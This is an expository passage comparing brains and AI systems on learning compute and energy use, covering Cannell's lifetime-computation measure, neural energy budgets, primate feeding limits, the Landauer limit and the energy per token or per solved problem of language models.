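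The bee may also rely more on inherited wiring than on learning. Khan and colleagues estimate that a typical insect has roughly as many synapses as its genome has base pairs, so the genome could in principle specify much of the wiring. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each holding 2 bits, and the brain has about 1.5 × 10^14 synapses by their count. With 25,000 synapses per bit, most of the detail in a human brain has to come from growth rules and experience.

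### Toddlers and apes

If the human lead came simply from a more powerful brain, people should be ahead of other apes in most kinds of thinking. Herrmann and colleagues (2007) tested this by giving the same set of tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks involved finding hidden objects, comparing quantities and understanding simple causes, including how to use a tool. The social tasks involved copying a demonstrated solution, following a gaze, using or giving a communicative signal, and working out what another individual intended.

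| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks, correct | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks, correct | 74% | 36% | 33% |

The children had much larger brains than the chimpanzees but did no better on the physical tasks. They scored about twice as high on the social tasks, and the difference was greatest in learning by demonstration, where most children copied the solution and most apes did not. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have specialized social skills that develop early and let them learn what their group knows.

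The primatologist Christophe Boesch and other critics objected that the comparison was unfair to the apes. Humans gave the demonstrations and signals, so the apes, unlike the children, had to understand another species. This could explain part of the social gap, but it does little to explain the equal scores on physical tasks. The difference in maturity also complicates the comparison. The children had years of growth and learning ahead of them, whereas many of the apes were adults or nearly so. Human adults would have done far better on the physical tasks too.

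Learning from others probably explains a large part of the adult lead. Human brains have not grown over the past ten thousand years, but in that time people developed writing, mathematics and engines. Capacity stayed roughly constant while the knowledge available to each child grew, and what people could do grew with it.

Brain size still matters. A chimpanzee given access to a library would not learn engineering, and absorbing what others know may require many neurons. In the production function introduced earlier, brain capacity and inherited culture look like complements. The toddler results suggest that a readiness to learn from others is also necessary, and extra neurons don't automatically provide it.

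### Lifetime computation

In 2022, Jacob Cannell proposed a measure that covers brains and artificial networks alike. He argues that the capability of a well-designed system tracks the total computation it has used for learning, which he calls cumulative optimization power:

P = C × T

For a network, P is its training compute. For an animal, C is the number of operations the brain performs per second and T is the time it takes to mature, in seconds. Cannell usually counts 100 operations per second for every synapse:

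| Brain | Synapses | Learning time (seconds) | P (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10^4 | 10^5 | 10^11 |
| Honeybee | 10^9 | 10^6 | 10^17 |
| Lizard | 10^10 | 10^7 | 10^19 |
| Cat | 10^12 | 2 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^12 | 10^8 | 2 × 10^22 |
| Human | 2 × 10^14 | 10^9 | 10^25 |

The networks fall between these. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, used 5 × 10^17 operations in training, slightly more than a bee. VPT, a program that learned to play the computer game Minecraft, used 5 × 10^22, slightly more than a raven. The language model GPT-3 used 3 × 10^23, not far below Cannell's figure of 10^24 for the language areas of a human brain.

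The intelligence ranking that P is meant to predict doesn't come from any test. Cannell asks readers to imagine a committee of experts and takes the order of the six animals to be obvious. He compares networks with animals by his own judgement, placing VPT somewhere between a cat and a raven. Honeybees and lizards can't take the same test as GPT-3, so it is hard to see an alternative, but P is being checked against the judgement of the person who proposed it.

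P puts all six animals in the expected order, but so does the number of synapses or the number of neurons alone, so multiplying by learning time doesn't improve the fit. Brain mass fails only because a cat's brain is heavier than a raven's, and the order of those two animals is also the least certain part of Cannell's ranking. He assumes that a cat has 1,000 synapses per neuron. Khan and colleagues give a total of about 10^13 synapses for the cat, which would raise its P to 2 × 10^22, the same as the raven's.

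The absolute values are much less certain than the order. Multiplying Carlsmith's range by a billion seconds (about 32 years) gives a human total between 10^22 and 10^26. GPT-3 could have used 30 times as much computation as a person, or one three-hundredth as much. Whether a given network has reached the human level of P depends almost entirely on where in that range the true value lies.

Large marine mammals fit less well, because the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice as many as a person. Cannell replies that the whale matures faster, has little opportunity to use tools in its environment, and has a body so large that the brain's energy use matters less. The first point fits his formula, since a shorter childhood lowers T. The second is about the kind of experience an animal gets, which P doesn't measure. The third may explain why the whale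 evolved so many neurons, but not why they don't make it more capable than a person. Cannell has a better answer for elephants, because their cortex has only about a third as many neurons as ours.

Cannell explains the human lead through both computation and culture. Humans have enlarged primate brains and a long childhood, and at some point they became good enough at passing on knowledge for it to accumulate. From then on, each person could learn from the experience of earlier generations as well as their own. Cannell thinks humans are unlikely to have a new brain design, because the main parts of the human brain also exist in other mammals and evolution had little time to produce a different design.

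The toddler experiment allows a rough check of P. If their neurons are equally active and have similar numbers of synapses, a child of two and a half with three times as many neurons as a ten-year-old chimpanzee has had about three quarters of the chimpanzee's lifetime computation. The equal scores on physical tasks are close to what P would predict, but the children's large advantage on social tasks is not. Some inherited difference in what children attend to would explain that advantage better. Cannell's account could accommodate such a difference, but P would not capture it.

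Artificial networks allow clearer tests because their training compute can vary while the data stay similar. Gopher and Chinchilla had nearly the same P, but Chinchilla performed much better because its developers divided the compute better between model size and data. Cannell excludes such cases by assuming an efficient design and a sensible division of resources. Without that assumption, the measure fails. The computers that maintained the cryptocurrency Ethereum learned nothing, although by his count they performed about 5 × 10^28 operations.

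OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP according to Epoch AI, twice Cannell's figure for a human lifetime. It knew more than any person but could not do many jobs that ordinary people do. Cannell had allowed for this by treating P as a constraint on capability, not a guarantee, and by expecting that some new algorithms might still be needed. This weaker claim is plausible, but only a capable system with a low P would count against it, not an incapable one with a high P.

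The animal evidence also can't show that computation explains differences in intelligence, because computation and sensory experience increase together across species. Cannell observes that animals with larger brains generally live longer, and that a brain's capacity tends to match the amount of sensory data it receives before maturity. A raven has had more computation than a bee, but by his estimates it has also had about a hundred times as much sensory input. Species would rank the same way if experience were what limited intelligence.

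## How does energy supply limit brains?

An animal has to eat more to support more neurons, so an apparent limit on computation may partly be a limit on energy. The adult human brain makes up 2 per cent of body weight but uses 20 to 25 per cent of the energy the body uses at rest. According to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, the brain's share is about 8 per cent in monkeys and apes in general and 3 to 4 per cent in most mammals. A resting person of 70 kilograms uses about 80 watts, so the brain uses 16 to 20 watts.

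Children's brains take a much larger share of the body's energy. Older estimates put the share at 87 per cent at birth, falling to 44 per cent by age five. Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, calculated the brain's glucose use from existing scans and found that the share peaks in childhood instead. At the peak, the brain's glucose use equals 66 per cent of resting metabolism, or 43 per cent of the energy a child needs in a day. PsyPost reports that this peak comes at age four and that total glucose use is highest at five. The brain has nearly finished growing by then, and *Using the Gibbs Function as a Measure of Human Brain Development Trends* links the peak to the density of synapses, which is also highest at about this age.

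Children also grow most slowly when their brains need the most energy, and growth speeds up again as the brain's demand falls. Kuzawa and colleagues take this as evidence that human children postpone growth to free up energy for their brains. Growth and the brain's energy demand both change with age, so they could be correlated for other reasons, but the explanation is at least workable. In *A model for brain life history evolution*, simulated individuals that have to balance their energy budget also grow slowly in childhood and have a growth spurt later.

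Thinking hard adds little to the brain's energy use. *The restless brain* reports that the increase during a task is often less than 5 per cent. For a 20-watt brain, that is less than 1 watt, or under one kilocalorie per hour. Energy therefore limits the brain an animal can sustain much more than it limits how hard the animal can think about a particular problem.

### What neurons use energy for

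A neuron at rest keeps most sodium ions outside its membrane, which creates a voltage. When it fires, sodium rushes in and a spike travels along its axon, the fibre that leads to other neurons. At each synapse, the spike can release a chemical, usually glutamate, which opens receptors that let sodium into the receiving neuron. Pumps then have to expel the sodium, using one molecule of ATP, the fuel for cells, for every three ions. Researchers can therefore estimate the energy a signal takes by counting ions.

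In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) estimated how much energy a spike uses in rodents. They calculated that at least 288 million sodium ions must enter a typical neuron for a spike to spread through it and its 4 centimetres of axon. They multiplied this by four because measurements on the squid giant axon had shown that sodium flowing in and potassium flowing out partly cancel. Pumping the sodium back out uses one ATP molecule for every three ions, which comes to 384 million ATP molecules per spike.

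Mammalian neurons turned out to be far more efficient than the squid's axon, and let in only 24 per cent more sodium than the minimum. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, therefore cut the energy for a spike by more than two thirds, which changed the whole budget:

| Share of signalling energy in the cortex | 2001 budget | 2012 budget |
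|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47% | 21% |
| Receptors that respond to incoming signals | 34% | 50% |
| Maintaining the resting voltage | 13% | 20% |
| Releasing and recycling glutamate | 6% | 9% |

Cell maintenance takes a further quarter to half of the brain's total energy. The shares are still uncertain. Even with maintenance included, the 2012 budget predicts 27 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, below the 33 to 50 measured in rats. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a 2025 review, suggests that researchers may have underestimated the energy needed to recycle the packets that hold glutamate.

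William Levy and Victoria Calvert divided the energy used by the human cortex differently in 2021. They counted the combining of incoming signals inside a neuron as computation, and the spikes and chemical release that pass the result on as communication. By this count, computation uses about 0.1 watts and communication 3.5 watts, the 35-fold difference that *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* cites. This is hard to reconcile with Howarth's budget, in which receiving signals takes more than twice as much energy as sending spikes. Humans have longer axons than rodents, which may explain some of the disagreement. But much of it probably comes from how each team classifies the processes, so the 35-fold figure is meaningful only under Levy and Calvert's definitions.

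Wiring matters regardless of that figure. As brains grow, their neurons lie farther apart and need longer axons. White matter, which consists of axons, therefore takes up a growing share of the brain's volume, as Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* describes. *Beyond scaling*, a paper from July 2026, argues that this makes communication the main obstacle to further growth.

### Sparse, slow and noisy signals

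If energy is scarce, a brain should represent information with few spikes. It should also avoid maintaining neurons that hardly ever fire, because a silent neuron still uses energy to pump out sodium. Attwell and Laughlin illustrate the compromise with a group of neurons that has to represent 100 conditions, one at a time. Giving each condition its own neuron takes 100 neurons, with one active. If a pair of active neurons represents each condition, 15 neurons are enough, because there are 105 ways to choose 2 out of 15.

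The table shows the energy each code uses, where one unit is the energy one silent neuron uses. Firing adds an estimated 1 unit per active neuron at 0.62 spikes per second, 6.4 units at 4 spikes per second and 64 units at 40.

| Active neurons | 0.62 spikes per second | 4 spikes per second | 40 spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 101 | 106 | 164 |
| 2 of 15 | 17 | 28 | 143 |
| 3 of 10 | 13 | 29 | 202 |
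| 4 of 9 | 13 | 35 | 265 |

At the lowest firing rate, silent neurons account for most of the energy, so having fewer neurons and activating more of them saves energy. At higher rates, spikes use most of the energy, and the most efficient code activates only 2 of 15 neurons. Fast firing lets other neurons detect a change sooner, so a brain that has to react quickly needs a sparser code. Attwell and Laughlin predicted that no more than 15 per cent of neurons should be active at once. Howarth's lower estimate of the energy per spike weakens this conclusion slightly. It reduces the extra energy at 4 spikes per second to about 4 units, and activating 3 of 10 neurons then uses slightly less energy than activating 2 of 15.

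Energy also limits signal speed. According to Scientific American, doubling the width of an axon doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40 per cent faster. At that rate, signals twice as fast would take about four times the energy. This is one reason axons in large brains do not thicken enough to make up for the longer distances.

Thinner axons use less energy, but noise limits how thin they can be. Sodium channels in the membrane open and close partly at random, and a very thin axon has so few of them that one opening by chance can start a spike. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that axons become unusable when their diameter falls to about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably produce about six false spikes per second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Adding channels would reduce the noise,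 but halving the relative noise takes four times as many channels if they open independently.

These calculations show that brains resemble an energy-saving design, but they don't prove that saving energy was the reason for the design, since thin axons also save space. Experiments that change the energy supply and look for changes in the neurons provide better evidence.

### What hungry animals give up

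Fruit flies without food stop using the neural pathways for long-term memory. When researchers forced these pathways back on, the flies could form memories again but were less likely to survive. In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) cite this result and look for similar energy savings in mammals. They fed adult male mice less for two to three weeks, until the mice fell to 85 per cent of their normal weight. Before each recording, the mice could eat until they were full, which ruled out the effects of immediate hunger. The researchers then recorded neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process images, while the mice watched films and moving stripes.

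The currents that excite these neurons were 29 per cent smaller than in well-fed mice, so reversing them took 29 per cent less ATP. If such currents account for 57 per cent of the energy for electrical signalling, as Padamsey and colleagues assume, the saving is about 17 per cent of that energy. Imaging with a fluorescent ATP sensor confirmed that the neurons used ATP more slowly.

The neurons still fired as often as before, because two changes made up for the weaker currents. Their electrical resistance rose by 22 per cent, so a given current changed the voltage more, and their resting voltage moved 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the threshold for firing. Both changes also made it easier for random fluctuations to push a neuron over the threshold.

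As a result, the neurons became less selective. A neuron in this area responds most strongly to stripes at a particular angle, and the range of angles that made it fire was 32 per cent wider in the food-restricted mice. A computer program could still use these mice's recorded activity to distinguish a film of a park from a film of a mouse cage, but it was worse at identifying which of 58 similar scenes a mouse was watching.

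The mice's behaviour changed in the same way. They had to find a hidden platform by swimming towards stripes at one angle and away from stripes at another. Food restriction made no measurable difference when the angles differed by 10 degrees, but the food-restricted mice did worse at 7.5 degrees. At 5 degrees, the gap between the groups was not statistically significant, so the behavioural evidence comes mainly from one level of difficulty.

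The thin, food-restricted mice had low levels of leptin, a hormone that fat cells release in proportion to the body's fat. When Padamsey and colleagues gave food-restricted mice leptin for ten days, the precision of their visual code returned to normal. Neurons therefore seem to save energy in response to a signal about the body's reserves, well before the brain runs out of fuel.

A 2024 follow-up, *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, found a smaller effect in females. Food restriction reduced the selectivity of their neurons by 13 per cent, compared with 27 per cent in males. The reduction in females was not statistically significant, but the study included only seven well-fed and nine food-restricted females, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

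### Feeding time and the number of neurons

A species can also adapt to scarcity by evolving fewer neurons. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40 per cent among six species of rodents and primates. The average is about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, or about 516 a day for a human brain with 86 billion.

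Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, used this figure to ask how large a brain a primate can support on raw food. Data on 11 primate species suggested that an animal with a body mass of M kilograms takes in about 25.35 × M^0.526 kilocalories per hour of feeding. Its body needs 70 × M^0.75 kilocalories a day, by a standard formula called Kleiber's law. With H hours of feeding and N billion neurons, the budget balances when

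H × 25.35 × M^0.526 = 70 × M^0.75 + 6 × N

Energy needs grow faster with body mass than intake does, so the surplus available for neurons rises and then falls as body mass increases. With eight hours of feeding a day, the surplus is greatest at 24 kilograms. An animal of that size eats about 1,080 kilocalories a day, its body uses 760, and the remaining 320 can support 53 billion neurons. At 100 kilograms, the surplus is only about 72 kilocalories, enough for 12 billion neurons. Ten hours of feeding a day could support at most 113 billion neurons, at a body mass of 64 kilograms.

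The same equation gives the feeding time for particular animals:

| | Body mass | Neurons | Hours of feeding per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | 125 kg | 33 billion | 8.8 |
| Gorilla with as many neurons as a human | 125 kg | 86 billion | 9.7 |
| Human on an ape's raw diet | 70 kg | 86 billion | 9.3 |

Gorillas feed for almost eight hours a day on average and sometimes for close to ten. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel conclude that gorillas have little time left to eat enough for a larger brain. They argue that our ancestors escaped this limit by cooking, which makes food faster to eat and easier to digest. They think this change probably came with *Homo erectus*, whose brain they estimate at 62 billion neurons. Observations of orangutans support the idea that food limits large apes. Orangutans lose weight when fruit is scarce, and those in the poorer forests of Borneo have smaller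 braincases than those in Sumatra.

The equation is weaker evidence than its precision suggests. The researchers estimated how much each of the 11 species ate per hour, rather than measuring it, by dividing the species' energy needs, taken from Kleiber's law, by its observed feeding time. An animal that stops eating because it is full will therefore appear to gather food slowly. The predicted feeding times also match the observed ones well partly because the observed times went into the equation.

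Diet is another difficulty for the model. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (2016) objects that most primates in the data eat plants and fruit, whereas early humans probably ate more meat and fat. National Geographic makes a similar point about gorillas, whose leafy diet contains few calories per mouthful. A richer diet would shorten feeding time with or without fire. The model makes it plausible that an animal living like a gorilla couldn't get enough energy for a human brain, but it can't show that cooking solved the problem.

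### How humans pay for their brains

In 1995, Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, that a smaller gut freed the energy for humans' larger brain. Human resting metabolism did not seem unusually high for our body size, so the energy had to come from another organ, and the gut also uses a lot of it. A better diet would have made a smaller gut possible, because rich food needs less digestion.

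If the hypothesis held for mammals in general, species with large brains should have small guts. Ana Navarrete and colleagues tested this in 2011 in 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. As *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress* recounts, they found no such relationship for the gut or any other expensive organ once they accounted for fat-free body mass. They did find that mammals with larger brains tended to carry less fat.

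The result counts strongly against a general rule, but it does not settle what happened in a single lineage. A household on a fixed income that spends more on rent has less left for food, yet rich households spend more on both. Species also differ in how much energy they take in, which can hide a trade-off that each of them faces. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* warns that simple correlations are a poor test of trade-offs and describes a relationship between brain size and mating system that disappeared when researchers accounted for foraging.

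Humans use more energy than other great apes. Herman Pontzer and colleagues (2016) measured total energy use in each species with doubly labelled water, which contains rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen. From the rates at which these leave the body, researchers can calculate how much carbon dioxide it produces, and so how much energy it uses. After adjusting for body size and physical activity, the team found that people use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans. Much of the difference came from humans' higher resting metabolism, contrary to what earlier researchers had assumed.

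The extra energy humans use is about enough to run their additional neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 46 to 66 billion more than the 20 to 40 billion in other great apes. At 6 kilocalories per billion neurons per day, the additional neurons need 280 to 400 kilocalories a day. Humans could therefore support their brains without shrinking another organ, although they also use more energy for reproduction, and some energy may have been reallocated. The measurements don't show how our ancestors obtained the additional food.

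African elephantfish, some of which have brains as large for their body size as ours, also seem to support larger brains by using more energy rather than by shrinking other organs. BioTechniques' *The burden of being brainy* describes a study of 30 species in which Kimberly Sukhum and colleagues found no strong relationship between brain size and the size of other organs. The species with larger brains used more oxygen and coped less well when it was scarce.

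### Cheaper neurons in birds

Evidence from birds suggests that the amount of energy a neuron needs can vary. If it were fixed, a species could have more neurons only by eating more or using less energy elsewhere. As described in the previous section, parrots and crows have very large numbers of neurons for the size of their brains. If each of those neurons used as much energy as a mammal's, they would be a heavy burden on a small flying animal.

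Kaya von Eugen and colleagues (2022) used PET scans to measure glucose use in pigeon brains. In awake birds, the average neuron used about 1.9 × 10^−9 micromoles of glucose per minute, roughly a third of the mammalian figure. This is 1.8 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, compared with 6 in the feeding model. At the pigeon's rate per neuron, a human brain would use about 8 watts, and the model's daily feeding time for a person on raw food would fall from 9.3 hours to 7.8, the same as a gorilla's.

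The low energy use of pigeon neurons loosens the limit on intelligence only if each neuron still computes enough. Bird neurons are small and lie close together, so they need less wiring, which would save energy. But if each one also computes less than a mammal neuron, the energy needed for a given amount of computation could be about the same. Crows succeed on tests designed for apes, which suggests that birds save at least some energy per computation. This evidence is indirect because von Eugen and colleagues scanned pigeons, and crow neurons may not use as little energy.

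### Energy flow as a measure of complexity

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson has proposed a much broader role for energy. In *Cosmic Evolution* (2001), he argues that the energy flowing through a system per second, divided by its mass, measures the system's complexity, whether it is a star, an organism or a machine. He calls this quantity energy rate density. His approximate values, converted to watts per kilogram, are:

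| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.00005 |
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Earth's climate system | 0.0075 |
| Plants | 0.09 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Modern society | 50 |

The values rise in the order in which these systems appeared. The idea behind them has a sound basis in physics, because an organized system that is out of balance with its surroundings decays unless energy flows through it. Living things and brains need a continuous supply of energy, so energy flow is an enabling factor for complexity in the sense used earlier.

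More energy flow per kilogram does not necessarily mean more complexity. By Kleiber's law, a 20-gram mouse uses about 9 watts per kilogram at rest, a person 1.2 and a five-tonne elephant 0.4. If complexity rose in proportion, the mouse would be more than seven times as complex as the person. A 60-watt incandescent bulb that weighs 30 grams reaches 2,000 watts per kilogram, far above any brain. Chaisson answers that each kind of system has an optimal range, beyond which more energy disrupts it. But then the measure can't rank anything until the range is known, and he offers no independent measure of complexity to check the ranking against. Cannell's ranking of brains by lifetime computation had the same weakness.

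For machines, power per kilogram also depends on how much of the machine is counted. A 30-gram processor chip that draws 300 watts uses 10,000 watts per kilogram, while the 10-kilogram computer around it uses a few dozen. If engineers redesign the chip to do the same calculations with half the power, the chip's power per kilogram falls by half.

Energy use per gram of brain is also a poor measure of ability within biology. A young child's brain uses more energy per gram than an adult's, although the adult can do far more. The pigeons in von Eugen's study used about 27 micromoles of glucose per 100 grams of brain per minute, or about 13 watts per kilogram, which is almost the same as a human brain.

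## How efficiently do machines turn energy into computation?

Engineers measure a processor's efficiency in operations per joule. Physics limits this number for any machine that erases information, and current chips are millions of times below the limit. Brains may be closer to it than chips, but which is more efficient depends on whether one counts operations, words or solved problems.

### The Landauer limit

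In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy it takes to erase one bit. Imagine a box that contains a single gas molecule, which stands for 0 in the left half and for 1 in the right half. Erasing the bit means resetting it to 0 whatever its value was. A piston can do this by moving slowly in from the right until it has halved the volume, which leaves the molecule on the left. One molecule at temperature T exerts a pressure of kT/V in a volume V, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin). Adding up pressure times change in volume, from half the box to the whole box, gives the piston's work:

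W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2

The molecule is no hotter afterwards, so all this work has gone into the surroundings as heat. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, that heat is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

A better mechanism couldn't avoid this heat. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, which lowers the entropy of the memory by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, which requires releasing at least kT ln 2 of heat into them at temperature T.

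The limit applies only to steps that lose information. A circuit that adds 3 and 5 and keeps only the 8 loses information, because the 8 could also have come from 2 and 6. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run every step backwards, and in principle it could produce arbitrarily little heat if it ran slowly enough. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) shows that copying bits into blank memory can also produce almost no heat, but only if the energy used to blank the memory isn't counted. A machine that keeps learning with a finite memory has to clear space repeatedly, so the limit applies to it.

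The need for reliability makes the limit hard to approach. Thermal noise can flip a bit protected by an energy barrier of height E with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT). With a barrier of kT ln 2, the probability is one half, so the memory is useless. A barrier of one electronvolt, 56 times higher, lowers it to about 10^−17. A device doesn't have to turn the barrier's energy into heat each time it switches, but ordinary transistors do lose energy this way.

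### How far chips are from the limit

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, estimate that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, performs about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. That is 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, enough to erase 250 million bits at the Landauer limit. An operation that turns two 16-bit numbers into one has to erase about 16 bits, so the H100 uses roughly 16 million times the minimum energy.

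To find out how much of this gap better engineering could close, Ho and colleagues modelled CMOS, the technology behind nearly all current processors. In their model, the energy per operation is

(switches × energy per switch) + (wires × wire length × capacitance per metre × voltage²)

The first term covers the transistors. Even the lowest energy per switch that the paper considers, 3 × 10^−20 joules, is about ten times the Landauer limit, and a 4-bit operation takes between 30 and 3,000 switches. The second term covers the wires between transistors, which the chip has to charge and discharge to send a signal. The paper uses wide ranges for all these quantities. Its median estimate for 16-bit operations is about 200 times the H100's efficiency, and it puts the room for improvement at 50- to 1,000-fold.

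Present technology could therefore become about 200 times more efficient, which would leave it a factor of about 80,000 from Landauer's limit. CMOS can't close that gap because it uses many switches for each operation and turns the energy on its wires into heat whenever the voltage changes. Landauer's limit doesn't require either loss, so a different kind of device might avoid them. Any irreversible machine would have to give off only the heat from erasing those 16 bits.

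### Moving data

Processors use much of their energy to move numbers around, and comparatively little to calculate with them. The engineer Mark Horowitz published these estimates:

| Operation | Picojoules |
|---|---|
| 32-bit addition | 0.1 |
| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 1.1 |
| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 |
| Access to the processor's registers | 6 |
| Access to the nearest cache (small memory on the chip) | 10 |
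| Access to the most distant cache | 100 |
| Fetch from off-chip memory | 1,300 to 2,600 |

Horowitz's absolute figures are out of date, since the H100 uses less energy for a whole 16-bit operation than he gives for the multiplication alone, but the ratios show why designers worry about memory. If a processor fetched a number from off-chip memory for every 32-bit multiplication, fetching would take more than 99 per cent of the energy. Using each fetched number in 1,000 multiplications would reduce the fetching energy to 1.3 to 2.6 picojoules per multiplication.

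AI companies reuse each parameter across many users' requests by processing the requests together, which is called batching. A model can also reuse parameters within a single request while it reads the prompt, because it processes all the input tokens in parallel, but it has to write its answer one token at a time. *The Cost of Context* (2026) measured energy use on Nvidia's A100 and found that, with efficient software, an output token took 750 to 850 times as much energy as an input token.

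A brain largely avoids the problem by storing the strength of each connection in the synapse that uses it. Jacob Cannell, who proposed the measure of lifetime computation described earlier, calculated that a computer with separate memory would need about 300 kilowatts just to read the same connection strengths. Reading 10^15 bits from a distance of 3 centimetres takes about 3,000 joules, and the computer would have to do it 100 times a second. The brain sends only the outputs of its neurons over such distances, and there are roughly 10,000 times fewer of those than connection strengths.

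### Energy per operation, per word and per problem

Olin-Ammentorp (2025) estimates in *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* that the brain performs about 20 trillion synaptic operations per joule. This is 14 times the H100's figure, though some chips come close to the brain's by working with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers. The estimate multiplies the number of synapses by an average firing rate of 0.7 spikes per second and divides by 20 watts. The paper gives 500 billion synapses, but the result requires about 500 trillion.

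The answer changes if one counts the FLOP needed to imitate a synapse instead of the synapse's own operations. Carlsmith's range for the whole brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, corresponds to 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. The brain could then be anywhere from a third as efficient as an H100 to 3,600 times as efficient. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, a forum post, objects to any such comparison because a machine's FLOP/s is the number of additions or multiplications it can deliver to a user each second, while synaptic operations have no fixed relation to any output. Under that definition of FLOP/s, a person who takes a minute to multiply two numbers performs about 0.02 FLOP/s.

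Words are easier to count, so people and language models can be compared by the energy they use per token. People speak 100 to 300 words a minute, and Olin-Ammentorp counts two tokens per word, so a 20-watt brain uses 2 to 6 joules per token. Measurements in *Photons = Tokens* (2026) convert to 0.36 to 7.2 joules per output token for language models. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) calculates 0.37 joules for a model with 120 billion parameters, but its simplified formula assigns more energy to an input token than to an output token, which contradicts the measurements in *The Cost of Context*. By these figures, language models use about as much energy per token as people do, and often less.

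But some models need many more tokens than others to do the same work. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared models with public parameters on the same tests. The number of tokens per attempt varied 6- to 14-fold between the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the energy per token varied independently by 3- to 10-fold. Token counts and energy measurements therefore gave different rankings of efficiency. Of the 21 configurations with the best trade-off between score and energy, 15 answered without a separate stage of reasoning.

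*Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) reports an average of 4,625 joules per response on problem-solving tasks with Nvidia's B200 processors, 25 times as much as for an ordinary conversation. A brain uses 4,625 joules in just under four minutes.

Suppose a person takes ten minutes to solve a problem and writes a 200-word answer (400 tokens). A model with 120 billion parameters solves the same problem, using the average 4,625 joules to generate 10,000 tokens, most of them reasoning. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the model performs 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP. The brain runs at 20 watts and performs 20 trillion synaptic operations per joule.

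| Energy per | Brain | Model | More efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | 0.05 picojoules | 1.9 picojoules | Brain, 39 times |
| Token written | 30 joules | 0.46 joules | Model, 65 times |
| Solved problem | 12,000 joules | 4,625 joules | Model, 2.6 times |
| Solved problem, if the model succeeds once in four attempts | 12,000 joules | 18,500 joules | Brain, 1.5 times |
| Solved problem, if the person needs only two minutes | 2,400 joules | 4,625 joules | Brain, 1.9 times |

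If the goal is to solve problems, energy per solved problem is the most useful of these figures, but it depends on what is counted. Counting the person's whole body, which uses about 80 watts at rest, instead of just the brain would quadruple the human figures. The model's figures would also rise if they included the data centre's cooling.

Learning also takes energy. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would use about 7 × 10^12 joules at the H100's rated efficiency. Spread over a billion responses, that is 7,000 joules each, more than generating the response takes, but over a trillion responses it is 7 joules each. The brain uses 1.3 × 10^10 joules in its first twenty years, which is 13,000 joules per problem when spread over a million problems in a lifetime.

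Olin-Ammentorp adds that people do part of the model's work. A driver has to notice an odd rumble from one wheel amid everything else on the road, decide that it matters, and put it into words before a language model can help. If writing the question and checking the answer take a minute each, they add 2,400 joules of brain energy to the model's side of the comparison. Batching is also much harder outside a data centre. A robot that has to react to its surroundings can't wait to combine its work with that of dozens of other users, so it loses much of the efficiency of batching.

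### Attempts at a general measure

Several researchers have tried to replace these separate comparisons with one ratio of intelligence to energy or power. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, proposes

Φ = P / I

where P is a system's power and I is a weighted sum of its scores on a list of tasks. A lower Φ is better. To connect this ratio with the Landauer limit, Perrier assumes that I is at most α × N, where N is the minimum number of bits the system has to erase and α is the intelligence it gets from each erasure. Over a time τ, the system uses F × N × kT ln 2 joules, where F is the overhead of its hardware. Dividing power by intelligence cancels N and leaves

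Φ ≥ F × kT ln 2 / (α × τ)

The derivation is correct if the assumption holds, but there is little reason to think it does. A reversible computer that gave the same answers with hardly any erasure would count as having hardly any intelligence. Perrier argues that planning has to merge possible histories and overwrite memory, which loses information. Existing machines plan this way, but it isn't clear that every machine would have to. The bound also can't be calculated for a real system until someone measures α. The paper's ranking, which puts brain-inspired chips above graphics processors and graphics processors above ordinary processors, also rests on assumed overheads.

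Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, measured real systems. They ran more than 20 small language models on eight kinds of processor, with a million queries, and calculated two ratios:

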